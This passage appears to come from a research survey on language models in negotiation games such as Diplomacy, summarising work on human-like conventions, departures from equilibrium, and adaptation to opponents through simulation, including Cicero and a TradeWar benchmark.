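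Language models might learn human conventions from the vast amount of human writing they are trained on, without an explicit anchor to human data. The evidence so far is mixed. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) cites earlier work showing that models and people can negotiate quite differently. Models also do not reliably find equilibria. *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026) cites tests in which they deviated systematically from Nash equilibrium in classic games.

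Research on other negotiation games has moved towards adapting to particular opponents. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026), a language model simulates its opponent before acting and adjusts over repeated negotiations. The paper proves that a fixed strategy can do arbitrarily badly in this setting. *TradeWar* (2026) provides a simulated trade negotiation for testing agents that adapt. Like Cicero's last step, search by opponent simulation looks for a good response to the players it faces and can work without finding an equilibrium.
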